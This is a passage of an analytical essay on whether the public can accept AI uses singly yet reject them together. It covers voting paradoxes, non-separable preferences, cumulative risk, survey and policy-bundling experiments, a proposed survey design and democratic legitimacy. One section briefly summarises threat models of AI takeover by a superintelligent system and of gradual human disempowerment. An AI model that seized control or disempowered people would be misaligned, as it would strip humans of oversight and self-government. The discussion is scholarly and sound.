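Each use has two supporters among the three people, but nobody supports all three uses. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied the same pattern in referendums, where the combination of winning answers can be the one the fewest people voted for.

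Polls on single uses put limits on how many people accept them all, but the limits are usually wide. If six uses each have 90% support, 10% of people oppose each one. If those six groups of opponents don't overlap at all, they make up 60% of the public, which leaves 40% who accept everything. If the same 10% oppose every use, 90% accept everything. For *n* uses with support *p*1 to *pn*, the rule is:

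*p*1 + … + *pn* − (*n* − 1) ≤ share who accept all ≤ the smallest *p*

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. If ten uses each have 90% support, it is possible that no one supports all ten. The same is true of four uses with 70% support each.

Pew found five areas in which most Americans wanted AI to play some role, with support ranging from 61% to 74%. The share who would accept all five could therefore be anything from 0% to 61%. If people's views on the five areas were unrelated, it would be about 15%. The true figure is probably higher, because people who like one use are somewhat more likely to like others. *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (Saari, 2001) traces such problems to a loss of information, and here the lost information is which answers each person gave.

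Someone can object to one of the three uses without rejecting the set, though. Ann would get her way on two uses if a government adopted all three, but only on exams if it adopted none. Assuming she cares about the three equally, she prefers all to none, and so do Ben and Carla. Brams and colleagues make a similar point about their own examples, noting that a winning combination may be nobody's first choice even when there is no other combination that most voters prefer to it.

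A majority can reject the set only if people care about different things or the opposition falls in a particular pattern. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives a minimal example of the first case, with three voters and two issues. In an AI version of the example, one person likes both the fraud software and facial recognition. A second likes the fraud software but objects more strongly to facial recognition. A third likes facial recognition but objects more strongly to the fraud software. Each use wins two votes to one, but the second and third people would rather have neither use than both. Miller calls them a "coalition of minorities".

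Majority votes among these three people would also go in a circle. Starting from nothing, one majority would add the fraud software, a different majority would then add facial recognition, and a third would scrap both. So a vote against the whole set doesn't obviously reflect what they want better than the votes for its parts. Miller shows that whenever each person's view of one issue doesn't depend on the others, only the package made up of the popular options could beat every alternative in a straight vote. So if a majority prefers something else to that package, no package beats all the others.

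The paradox named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe can arise even when people care about the same things. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example in which five voters decide on three proposals. Two voters support all three. The other three voters each support only one, and no two of them support the same one. Every proposal therefore passes with three votes out of five. But those three voters disagree with two of the three results, so they would rather reject all the proposals than accept them all. If the proposals were uses of AI, 60% of people would approve each one and 60% would prefer to have none of them.

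The Ostrogorski paradox applies this to an election. One party promises all three uses and its rival promises none. The first party has the more popular position on every use but loses, because three out of five voters agree with its rival on two of the three uses.

If people weigh the uses equally, a majority can't reject the whole when average support for the parts is high enough. Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox can't occur when the average majority across the issues is at least three quarters. If average support is at least 75%, at most a quarter of all the answers are "no". A person who prefers none of the uses to all of them must have said "no" to more than half. If more than half the public did that, their refusals alone would exceed a quarter of all answers. A majority therefore can't reject six uses together if each has 90% support. Pew's five areas average 68%,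 so a majority could in principle reject all five together, but only if slightly more than half the public opposed three areas each and almost nobody else opposed any.

Wagner's rule gives much less protection if people care about different uses. If ten people each oppose a different one of ten uses, and each cares more about that use than about the other nine combined, every use has 90% support, yet all ten people would rather have no AI than the full set. Baharav and colleagues extended Wagner's rule to cases like this, but the three-quarters threshold must then be met after weighting each answer by how much it matters to the person giving it, which few AI polls measure. Conitzer and Xia, in *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, found that the problem disappears if everyone ranks the issues in the same order of importance and each issue outweighs all those below it combined. If the whole public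 cared most about autonomous weapons, next most about policing, and so on, the package of popular choices would beat every other package.

Something like this has happened in real votes. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, and Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. No voter had chosen the county's winning side on all 28, which is unsurprising given the 268 million possible combinations. Three environmental bond measures are a fairer test. The county approved two and rejected the third, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

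Every person in these examples could give the same answers every month in a panel survey, however the questions were worded. Stable opinions about single uses therefore don't guarantee that the public accepts the whole set.

### Views that depend on what else is in force

Ann's view of exam marking didn't depend on what the police were doing. Political scientists call such preferences separable. Many people's preferences about AI are presumably not separable, especially where one system makes another more intrusive.

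Suppose a woman gains 4 points of safety from each police camera system. Her loss of privacy, in points, equals the square of the number of systems, because each new one lets the police piece together more of her day.

| Camera systems in force | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value to her | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

Suppose a person would accept any two of five AI systems, but considers having all five worse than having any smaller number, including none. If a pollster asks her about each system separately, and she assumes each time that the others don't exist, she says yes five times. If everyone shared her view, each system would have 100% support, but everyone would rather have none than all five. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that majority votes on separate issues can select the outcome that every voter likes least. They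 also found an example of such a paradox in an internet vote.

One remedy they consider is to vote on the issues in sequence, so that people know what has already passed. This works for the cameras, because the public would approve the first two systems and refuse the third, which would lower the value from 4 to 3. A poll could imitate this by telling people which systems are already running. Without that information, people have to guess, and the same woman could answer yes if she thinks her town has no cameras but no if she thinks it has two.

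Her answers would also change over time. If the police installed two systems between interviews, she would switch from supporting another system to opposing it. In Converse's panel, she might have looked like someone who answered at random, even though the values in her table hadn't changed.

Dean Lacy's *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001) applies this idea to question order. In his model, a person asked first about facial recognition answers as if everything else will stay as it is. If she has just been asked about drones, she may answer as if she had already gotten what she wants on drones. The exact condition, restated in *Errata* (Lacy 2001), is that question order changes a person's answer if and only if her preferences on the two issues are non-separable and what she wants on the other issue differs from the current situation.

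Lacy tested this with a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio. Much of the public had non-separable preferences on a wide range of issues. Question order changed the overall responses on those issues, but not on issues where most people's preferences were separable. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) reports two survey experiments in which non-separable preferences explained the effects of question order, while political information, party and ideology did not. If order effects came mainly from people with no real opinion, less informed people should have shown more of them.

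This suggests another explanation for the Cold War survey result, in which far more people supported admitting communist reporters when they had first been asked about American reporters in Russia. Zaller and Feldman's theory can explain the difference, but so can a stable non-separable preference. Someone who had believed for years in "let theirs in if they let ours in" would also have answered differently in the two versions, so the totals fit both explanations.

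Non-separable preferences are common in theory too. Two uses of AI produce four possible outcomes (both, either one alone, or neither), which a person can rank in 24 ways. Miller notes that only eight of these rankings are consistent with separability. That count doesn't show how common each ranking is in practice, and people may well judge AI in weather forecasting without considering AI in tax offices. Opinions of one use should depend most on another when the two share data, share a purpose or affect the same people.

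### Totals that no single question mentions

Suppose a government runs twenty AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Over ten years it is 98%. If pollsters asked about each system separately and accurately stated its risk, respondents would never see the combined annual risk of 33%.

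The yearly chance of at least one failure depends on how the failures are related. If all twenty systems ran on the same underlying model and always failed together, the chance would be only 2%, but every failure would involve all twenty. If no two ever failed in the same year, the chance would be 40%. The expected number of failures is 0.4 a year in every case, so the figure for independent failures is neither the worst case nor the best.

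A large total risk doesn't by itself make it reasonable to reject the set. If each system is worth having despite its 2% risk, and the benefits and harms simply add up, then twenty systems are worth twenty times as much as one. Someone who accepts each system but refuses all twenty may have rounded 2% down to zero, a mistake she might correct on seeing the total. Or she may think that a country can cope with one failure in a year but not with three, or have a limit on the total risk she will accept. Either of these last two reasons would make her preferences non-separable, like those of the woman with the cameras.

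People do seem to underestimate how small risks add up. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the tiny risk of a serious accident on one car trip, and told others the risk over a lifetime of driving. Those who saw the lifetime figure were more favorable to seat belts. Both figures described the same underlying risk, so this was close to an equivalence frame, although few people could have calculated one from the other in their heads. A survey that gave people the combined risk of twenty AI systems might lower support in the same way, and it would be hard to call that manipulation.

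Some writers on AI risk worry about harm that builds up without any system failing, which leaves no failures to count. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. The second kind begins with many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, none of which would look existential when it happened. Together they weaken society until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

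*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content, and a company has to attract workers and customers. Each time AI replaces some human contribution, that dependence weakens a little. The effects can reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the rules. People could lose influence this way without anyone building a hostile machine or making a decision that looks reckless at the time.

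Both works offer arguments rather than measurements, and both face serious objections. Elections and courts could keep a government responsive even if it no longer needed its citizens' labor, and people might notice their loss of influence and reverse it. Neither work gives a threshold for how many uses of AI would be too many, so a pollster couldn't add up the danger as with the twenty systems. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, voting in sequence would offer less protection here than it does against cameras, because it relies on people being able to refuse the next system, and each approval would weaken that ability.

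Some people may have a stable opinion about each of twenty AI systems but no real opinion about all twenty together. Others already have an opinion about the whole, such as the Americans who told Pew that they mainly feared losing control of AI.

### One at a time or side by side

In the cases above, people who reject a set have a reason that involves the set. People can also change their judgement only because of what else they are shown. In Christopher Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998), some people priced a set of 24 pieces of dinnerware, all in good condition, while others priced the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of which were broken. The first group offered about $33 and the second about $23. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one, $32 against $30, since it had seven more usable pieces.

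Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but most know that broken saucers are bad. The same could apply to AI. A person who reads that a program identifies suspects correctly 94% of the time may not know whether that is good, and so may judge the program by whether the police make her uneasy. If the next program on the list is correct 99% of the time, the first looks inaccurate by comparison. A list of ten uses might also make people notice how many uses there are, which a question about one use cannot do.

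People might rate a package of nine popular AI uses and one repellent one lower than the nine alone. It would be rash to call that a bias, because a citizen can't discard a system that the police have installed the way they could throw away a broken saucer from a set of dishes.

The effect seems solid, and a large replication project called Many Labs 2 found it again in 2018. Researchers disagree about whether to trust the judgements people make when they see options together or one at a time. Joint evaluation gives people more information, which is a reason to prefer it. But Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that comparison makes people exaggerate differences that will hardly matter to them afterwards, because they will live with only one of the options. This argument only partly fits AI, because people usually deal with one system at a time, at the benefits office or the airport, but live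 with the effects of all of them.

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found a different problem in surveys that ask how much people would pay for public goods. For *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), they asked some Canadians only about better equipment and staff for disaster rescue, and the median offer was $25. Others first said what they would pay for environmental services as a whole, which included disaster preparedness. Their median was $50, but when they divided it up, the median share for rescue was $1. The value people put on rescue therefore depended on whether the questions started with rescue or with the whole. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't grow much with the size of the cause.

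Some economists who defended such surveys replied that the questions were too vague for people to know what they were buying. Others replied that people have limited incomes, and that someone who has already paid for one good often needs the next one less. In that case the answers would be sensible and would reflect non-separable preferences. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, critics of the surveys, proposed a check in 1994. Researchers would ask one group what they would pay for A, a second what they would pay for B if they already had A, and a third what they would pay for both. If people have consistent preferences, the first two amounts should add up to the third, apart from small effects of having spent the money. Diamond and Hausman argued that the surveys failed this check, and defenders blamed poorly designed questionnaires.

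In polls about AI, the part-whole problem could hide people's rejection of a set of systems as easily as create it. If people respond to the general idea of "AI in government", they may rate fifty systems about the same as one. A pollster who finds 60% support for one system and 58% for fifty would be wrong to conclude that people have no objection to the other forty-nine, because respondents may not have considered the number.

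These effects aren't compatible with perfectly stable opinions, because people's judgments change while the facts stay the same. In a single poll, though, they look just like the order effects that Lacy attributes to firm, non-separable preferences. Telling every respondent which other systems are in force would help to distinguish the two explanations. If question order still changed the answers, people would be reacting to the questionnaire; otherwise, they had probably been making different assumptions about which systems were in force.

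### When the whole is more popular than its parts

Majorities can also reject every part and approve the whole. If everyone in the five-voter example swapped their yes and no answers, each use would have only 40% support, but 60% of people would prefer having all three to having none. A government that dropped each use because a majority opposed it would end up with none, the outcome most people liked less.

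The value of one use can also depend on another. Miller gives the example of two public works projects that have little value unless both go ahead. Similarly, a person might reject a program that flags suspicious tax returns and see no point in one that checks such flags for bias, but welcome the two together. The Swiss pension packages worked this way, since adding compensation made previously rejected cuts acceptable.

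Benefits can also add up unnoticed. If twenty independent AI research projects each have a 2% chance of producing a major new medicine, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. People polled about just one of these projects might consider it a waste of money.

A popular name can also lead people to judge a whole differently from its parts, even when they have thought little about either. Many people might support "a modern health service that uses AI" and then object to automated triage, automated diagnosis and the sharing of patient records when a pollster lists them. Some will have weighed the whole against its parts, but others will have liked the word "modern" and may withdraw their support once they see the list.

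## Does the public accept AI uses singly that it would reject together?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some people to judge several uses of AI one at a time and others to judge the same uses as a package. Eriksson and colleagues covered 100 uses but collected a separate rating for each. Any answer therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. The best is a randomized British experiment on government AI, though it did not show people a package of uses. American interviews about personal and social effects are weaker because participants sorted themselves into the groups being compared. An abandoned smart-city project in Toronto is weaker evidence still. Experiments on packages of climate, transport and budget policies are well designed, but they concern other subjects and their results conflict.

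*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked members of the public to judge both AI's overall impact on society and its effect on a list of areas. Of the respondents, 83% thought the overall impact was negative, and 56% saw no net benefit in any area. At least 27% (83 − 56) must therefore have seen a net benefit in some area and still judged the overall impact negative. These judgments are compatible, since one good area may not make up for several bad ones.

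Only 3% of the survey's respondents thought AI was doing no net harm in any area, so few of them could have approved of every part and rejected the whole. But these respondents were much more pessimistic than the Americans in the Annenberg survey, about 40% of whom expected AI to affect the country negatively. In a more optimistic sample, more people would approve of every part, so more could show this pattern. Each area also includes multiple uses, so people could accept each use in an area and still think AI does net harm there.

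### Useful systems that cost people a sense of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyzed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom recruited through Prolific. Each person read about three government tasks: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and judging the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. For each task, they read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. In one, human officials did the work. In another, an AI system did it and brought clear benefits, such as faster tax refunds. The other three repeated this favorable account, and each added one problem: the state could no longer manage without the system, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

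People who read the purely favorable description trusted the government more than people who read about human officials (3.71 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14. Wuttke and colleagues worry about a "failure by success", in which people approve of efficient systems, governments adopt more of them, and citizens end up feeling shut out.

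People could approve of every system and still reject the set if the gains in trust leveled off while the losses of control kept adding up. The gains might level off because a faster tax refund can only please people so much. The experiment can't show whether the losses add up, because each participant judged only one system. Even if they do, they couldn't continue at this rate for long, since eight systems would take the average to the top of the scale.

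The measures also overlap with the descriptions. One of the two statements about trust was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI made the decisions quicker. One of the two statements about control mentioned "anonymous forces", a phrase that fits software fairly well. Part of both effects may therefore come from participants repeating what they had read.

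Another result bears more directly on bundles. After reading about human officials, 45.4% of people wanted the state to use more AI. After the favorable AI description, only 23% did. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the system in the description had largely met the demand. If so, people's support for another use depends on what they think is already in force, as with the woman and the police cameras. There is a duller explanation, though. The tax and welfare descriptions with human officials dwelt on delays and mistakes, which would make more AI look attractive to almost anyone. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of the same people who felt a lack of control, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

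The descriptions that added a problem had much larger effects. The average feeling of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and 66% to 70% of people wanted less AI. But these descriptions were strongly worded, and one described a tax office "at the mercy of the AI system" after laying off its auditors. The results show how people react to a system that has gone wrong, whereas the twenty systems in a bundle might all be working well.

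The same data, which Wuttke and colleagues have published, could provide a rough test of whether unease builds up. By the time people reached their third task, some had read about AI in two other offices and others had read about it in none, depending on random assignment. If the favorable description reduced people's sense of control more when they had already read about two other AI systems, the losses would seem to accumulate. Finding no such difference would be only weak evidence against this, because each description asked people to imagine how their country worked, and they may have started afresh each time.

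*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey that showed each respondent five existing uses of AI, drawn at random from a larger set, and then asked how much they supported developing AI. Comparing people who saw different lists could show whether more worrying uses lower support, but not whether listing more uses does, because everyone saw five.

### Thinking of oneself and thinking of society

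People asked about one product may consider whether it helps them, while people asked about a whole set may consider what it would do to the country. The Second Raven poll of 30 October 2025 found signs of this divide. Its 500 respondents said whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about.

| What people had considered | Share of respondents | Agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagreed |
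|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Those who considered society mentioned job losses most often, followed closely by privacy and surveillance. This group had only about 180 people, so chance could explain the 8-point lead for drawbacks in that row, but it could not explain the gap between the two rows.

Second Raven attributes the opposite answers entirely to what people had in mind. The study's design can't establish this, because people chose what to consider and explained it only after answering. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason may cite job losses when an interviewer asks about it. People critical of AI may also follow the news more closely and so have more to say about society. Second Raven published the results in its own newsletter and gave little detail on how it sorted the interviews.

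To test whether people answer differently when they think about society, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample about their own lives and the other half about the country. Answers to YouGov's August 2025 question, which specified "for society", leaned toward drawbacks, as Second Raven would predict, but YouGov also offered different answer options to different people.

People can also be more accepting of AI for others than for themselves. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), participants rated AI agents with social abilities in 12 scenarios, such as helping people find their way around a hospital. In every scenario, they were more inclined to be glad that others could use the agent than to seek it out themselves, by an average of 0.20 points. These results would be weak support for a company's claim that the public wants such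 agents in society, because participants judged each scenario separately. Someone can be glad that another patient can ask a machine for directions without wanting machines to staff the hospital.

### Toronto's smart city

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, took on a plan for a "smart city" district on Toronto's waterfront. Sensors throughout the district would collect data, and software would use it to manage things like energy use, parking and waste. Some of these uses sound harmless on their own. Presumably, few people would object to a sensor that alerts the city when a bin is full. But together the uses alarmed activists, academics, journalists and residents, who raised concerns about surveillance, privacy and social justice. The company gave up the plan after three years.

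When Sidewalk Labs withdrew from its Toronto project in May 2020, its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said that economic uncertainty had made the project too difficult to finance without sacrificing core parts of the plan. The withdrawal therefore doesn't clearly show that Toronto rejected a whole whose parts it would have accepted. Companies would rather blame the economy than their critics, but the pandemic had just made the property market uncertain. Public opposition and the economy could both be partly responsible, since years of dispute had kept the project from being built before the economy turned.

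Even if the opposition did stop the project, the campaigners were not a representative sample of the city's residents, and nobody randomly assigned some residents to be asked about the bins and others about the district. Some opponents may have objected mainly to a Google affiliate collecting the data, in which case they might have rejected the bins too. The other well-known backlashes against public-sector AI don't answer the question either, because they mostly concern single systems. Britain dropped an algorithm for setting exam grades in 2020, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021 after authorities using fraud-detection software had wrongly accused thousands of families.

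### Climate policies in company

Politicians often attach other measures to climate laws in the hope of winning votes, so climate policy researchers have run experiments on whether this works, with mixed results. Similar experiments are missing for AI.

For *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) ran conjoint experiments in the summer of 2019 in which 2,476 Americans chose between pairs of climate packages. Adding a social program such as affordable housing or a $15 minimum wage raised the chance that people chose a package by 7 to 11 percentage points, and adding an economic program such as a job guarantee raised it by 6 to 12. Costs had a larger effect. A package that added $55 a month to household energy bills was 21 points less likely to be chosen than one that added $10.

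*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) found no such gains. In 2021 the researchers asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, including a carbon tax and subsidies for research. A control group judged each policy alone, and four other groups judged it together with one extra measure. In the table, support runs from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

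| Extra measure | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | | 0.27 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Adding a pause on regulations to climate policies was meant to attract conservatives, but their support rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, while liberals' support fell from 0.71 to 0.59. In a UC Santa Barbara news article, *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, co-author Leaf Van Boven explains that people oppose policies they dislike more strongly than they support policies they like. This fits the conservatives' answers well, because adding a measure they favored should have raised their support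 noticeably if they had simply averaged their opinions of the two.

The conflict between the two studies is probably smaller than it looks. Bergquist and colleagues made people choose between packages, and someone who likes one package slightly more will choose it every time. A small gain in approval can therefore produce a large gain in choices. Marshall and colleagues measured approval itself, so the same gain might have been too small for them to detect. The later study also didn't include the two extra measures that helped most in the earlier one, a job guarantee and affordable housing.

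### What counts as a gain

Whether a package looks popular also depends on what researchers compare it with. Wicki, Huber and Bernauer (2020), in *Can policy-packaging increase public support for costly policies*, describe a 2008 survey of Swedish car owners by Eriksson, Garvill and Nordlund. Support for a higher fuel tax rose by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale when it was combined with better public transport, and by 1.32 points when it was combined with subsidies. Yet car owners liked these packages less than the public transport improvements or subsidies alone, because they focused on the tax.

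In a December 2017 experiment, Wicki and colleagues asked 2,034 Swiss citizens to choose between packages of measures against vehicle emissions. Adding an information campaign, a trial period or expert involvement raised support. The researchers had expected these additions to help most alongside taxes and charges, but found no evidence of that. Each part seemed to contribute about the same amount whatever it came with, as it should if preferences are separable. But every respondent saw complete packages, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged a measure on its own.

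*The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) is the largest comparison of single measures with packages. It covered 9,115 people in Germany and the United States. They first judged single measures to reduce meat eating or the use of fossil-fuel cars, such as taxes, subsidies and stricter standards. About 3,000 of them then judged packages of four such measures.

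People found the packages more restrictive than the single measures, by 0.13 points in Germany and 0.16 in the United States on a seven-point scale. These are small differences for proposals with four times as many measures in them. If people had added up the restrictions, the gap should have been much larger. This looks like the part-whole problem that Kahneman and Knetsch found, which could also hide a real objection to a bundle of AI systems. (The order may have mattered too, since the packages always came after the single measures.)

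Individual measures also affected people's choices less inside a package. A large tax increase lowered the chance that Americans chose a proposal by 27.2 percentage points on its own and by 18.2 points as part of a package. Fesenfeld found that packaging didn't reverse people's preferences, and that costly measures won more support alongside popular ones. In Germany, an estimated 59% would choose a package with a high fuel tax, strong support for cleaner transport and strict standards for car makers. The estimate was 30% for the same tax with no compensation.

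### Austerity in general and in particular

Europeans are more likely to support austerity in general than most specific austerity packages. *Why Austerity* (Bansak, Bechtel and Margalit, 2021) reports a 2015 survey of 14,800 people in Italy, Spain, France, Greece and the United Kingdom, which asked whether their government should respond to the financial crisis by cutting spending and debt or by spending more. Most people in every country chose cuts. In 2019, the researchers showed 3,950 Italians and Spaniards specific packages of cuts and tax rises. On average, only 42.5% of Italians and 36.5% of Spaniards would have voted for a given package.

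Part of the drop comes from a difference between the questions. The general question offered higher spending and higher debt as the only alternative, while people could vote against a specific package without accepting anything else. The packages were also random combinations, and some included pension cuts of up to 30% that no sensible government would propose. Packages modeled on those that governments had adopted did better. Bansak and colleagues estimated that Italy's would get 47% support in Italy and Spain's about 50% in Spain.

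Support for "a modern health service that uses AI" could shrink in the same way once a government had to name the systems. People may also judge a package partly by who endorses it. Even a small ideological distance between someone's own party and the party endorsing an austerity package lowered support by 10 to 20 points, about as much as raising the package's pension cuts from zero to 30%.

Most of these packages mix measures that people like with measures that they dislike, whereas the worry about AI concerns sets of uses that people like individually. The nearest case is Marshall and colleagues' pairing of climate policies with better roads and railways. Both are fairly popular, and the pair got about as much support as the climate policies alone. That is mildly reassuring, but it involved only two measures, and a new railway doesn't make a carbon tax more intrusive the way a second camera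 system makes the first one more intrusive.

### An experiment that would answer the question

An ordinary online survey could run the missing test. Researchers would pick six uses of AI and randomly divide people into three groups:

- The singles group judges the six uses one at a time, in random order. Each question asks people to assume that none of the other five is in force.
- The package group gives one answer about all six: should the government adopt them all, or none?
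- The add-on group learns that five of the uses are already in force and decides whether to adopt the remaining one, which a computer picks at random for each person.

Support for the package should be compared with the share of the singles group who approve of every use. Comparing it with average support for the single uses would be misleading, because different people may object to different uses. Suppose each of the six uses has 70% support in the singles group, but only 40% of that group approve of all six. If the package has 50% support, the 20-point drop from 70% looks like a rejection of the whole, even though support for the package is above 40%.

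People who want each of the six uses, and whose view of one doesn't depend on the others, should prefer all six to none. Support for the package should therefore be at least as high as the benchmark, and could easily be higher, because someone may dislike one use but accept it to get the other five. If the benchmark is 40% and only 35% support the package, at least 5% of people approve of every use but reject the package. The share could be larger, since some of the 35% may object to at least one use.

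The add-on group helps explain a shortfall. If people approve of facial recognition less often when they know that five other systems are running, their view of it depends on what is already in force. That alone wouldn't prove that they reject the set. The woman with the cameras, for example, would refuse a third system even though she prefers three to none. But if the add-on group approves just as often as the singles group, and the package still falls short, the likelier cause is seeing all six uses side by side.

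To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, at the usual 5% level of significance and with support near 50%, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

That makes about 4,700 people in all, roughly half as many as Jungherr and colleagues surveyed about military AI. The add-on group would have about 260 people for each use, enough to detect a 5-point gap averaged over the six uses. A gap in any single use would have to be about 9 points to be detected.

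### How slips could hide the result

Careless answers could distort the results of this experiment without anyone noticing. Suppose people give the wrong answer 5% of the time, because they misread a question or click the wrong button. If the entire public accepted everything, 95% would say they accept the package, which takes one answer. The benchmark would be only 74% (0.95⁶), because it requires six correct answers in a row.

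This makes the package look more popular by comparison than it is, so it can hide the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose 60% of people accept each of the six uses singly, the other 40% each object to exactly one, and only 50% accept the package.

| | True share | Share the survey would find |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of all six uses singly | 60% | 46% |
| Approve of the package | 50% | 50% |

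At least 10% of the public approve of every AI use in the package but reject the package as a whole. The survey would still show the package 4 points ahead of the benchmark, and a minister could cite that as proof that people were happy with all of it.

A 5% slip rate is realistic. Clayton and colleagues repeated ordinary questions after a week, and the answers imply slip rates of about 2% to 7%. At 15%, the rate in their conjoint tasks, a person who accepts all six uses would report accepting all six only 38% of the time.

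Researchers could estimate the slip rate with a repeated question, as in a conjoint, and then correct the benchmark. At a 5% slip rate, the correction would widen the benchmark's margin of error by about a third, so the singles group would need well over 1,570 people. Asking people to confirm each answer would also catch some wrong clicks. Confirmation wouldn't help with people who have mixed feelings and would answer differently next week. They may have no fixed view on whether they accept all six.

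Another weakness of the singles group is that by the sixth question, people have read about five other uses. They have almost seen the package, whatever the instructions tell them to assume. Because the order is random, researchers can compare approval of the same use when it comes first and when it comes last. If approval is lower when it comes last, the benchmark already includes some of the effect that the package group is meant to measure, and the true shortfall is larger than the measured one.

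The result would also depend heavily on which six uses the researchers chose. Six unrelated uses, such as forecasting the weather and developing medicines, would probably show no shortfall. Six systems that share data about the same people, such as welfare claimants, would be much more likely to show one. Either side of the debate could pick a set that suits its case, so the fairest choice would be six systems that one government actually plans to run. Leaving out the government's name would help keep people from answering based on their opinion of the party in power.

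## What would this mean for democratic legitimacy?

Suppose a research team ran that experiment and found a real shortfall, with many people approving of every use of AI in a set but rejecting the set. A critic of the government running those systems might argue:

1. A majority approved of each use.
2. Majority approval of each use doesn't imply majority approval of all of them together.
3. So the public never consented to the whole.

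If this is right, a government could lose its claim to public consent even when everything it does is popular. But a decision is democratically legitimate when citizens have reason to accept it because of how it was authorised, so opinion polls alone can't settle whether a government is legitimate.

### Was it ever consent?

The claim about parts and wholes is true, as the example of five voters and three proposals showed, but the claims before and after it are weaker.

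Consent normally changes what another person may do. A patient who signs a consent form, for example, gives her surgeon permission to operate. Someone who tells Pew that AI should help find benefit fraud gives nobody permission. Nobody told her that anything depended on her answer, she can't answer for anyone else, and she can't withdraw her answer once the software is in use. She also judged only a description of the software. As the German hospital experiment showed, a different description could have changed her answer, and governments rarely build exactly what a pollster had in mind.

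Defenders of polls can reply that a poll is evidence of what people would consent to if formally asked. That is a reasonable use of polls, but hypothetical consent binds people weakly, if at all. Criticizing John Rawls's theory of justice, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". So if the critic's first premise rests on polls, people did not consent to the parts either.

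The conclusion also goes too far. If majorities for the parts don't guarantee a majority for the whole, then nobody knows whether the public accepts the whole, and it may well do so. The critic can only say that the government hasn't shown consent, which is still a problem for a minister who cites six polls as proof of it.

A bigger difficulty is that the same reasoning would make almost everything governments do illegitimate. No American has ever voted on the whole federal tax code, which Congress built in pieces over many decades, and few people consider it illegitimate for that reason. But Congress can review and rewrite the whole code, as it did in 1986, and voters can punish members who refuse to.

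Often nobody decides how many uses of AI there should be in total. In December 2024, American federal agencies listed more than 1,700. The list made the total public, but no official had decided what it should be. Most companies don't even have to publish a list. A bank, an employer, a landlord and an insurer may each have a good reason to buy screening software, but a woman rejected by all four programs has nobody to complain to about their combined effect.

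This suggests a better version of the critic's argument, one that doesn't need polls. Someone with authority approved each system, but nobody with authority approved the combination or was in a position to refuse it. So nobody authorised the effects that only the combination has, such as a loss of privacy that grows faster than the number of cameras.

A legislature can fairly be said to permit a risk it did not stop only if legislators know the total risk and can act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) warns that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. (Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, so he has an interest in how Congress acts.) If he is even roughly right, silence from Congress is weak evidence of permission.

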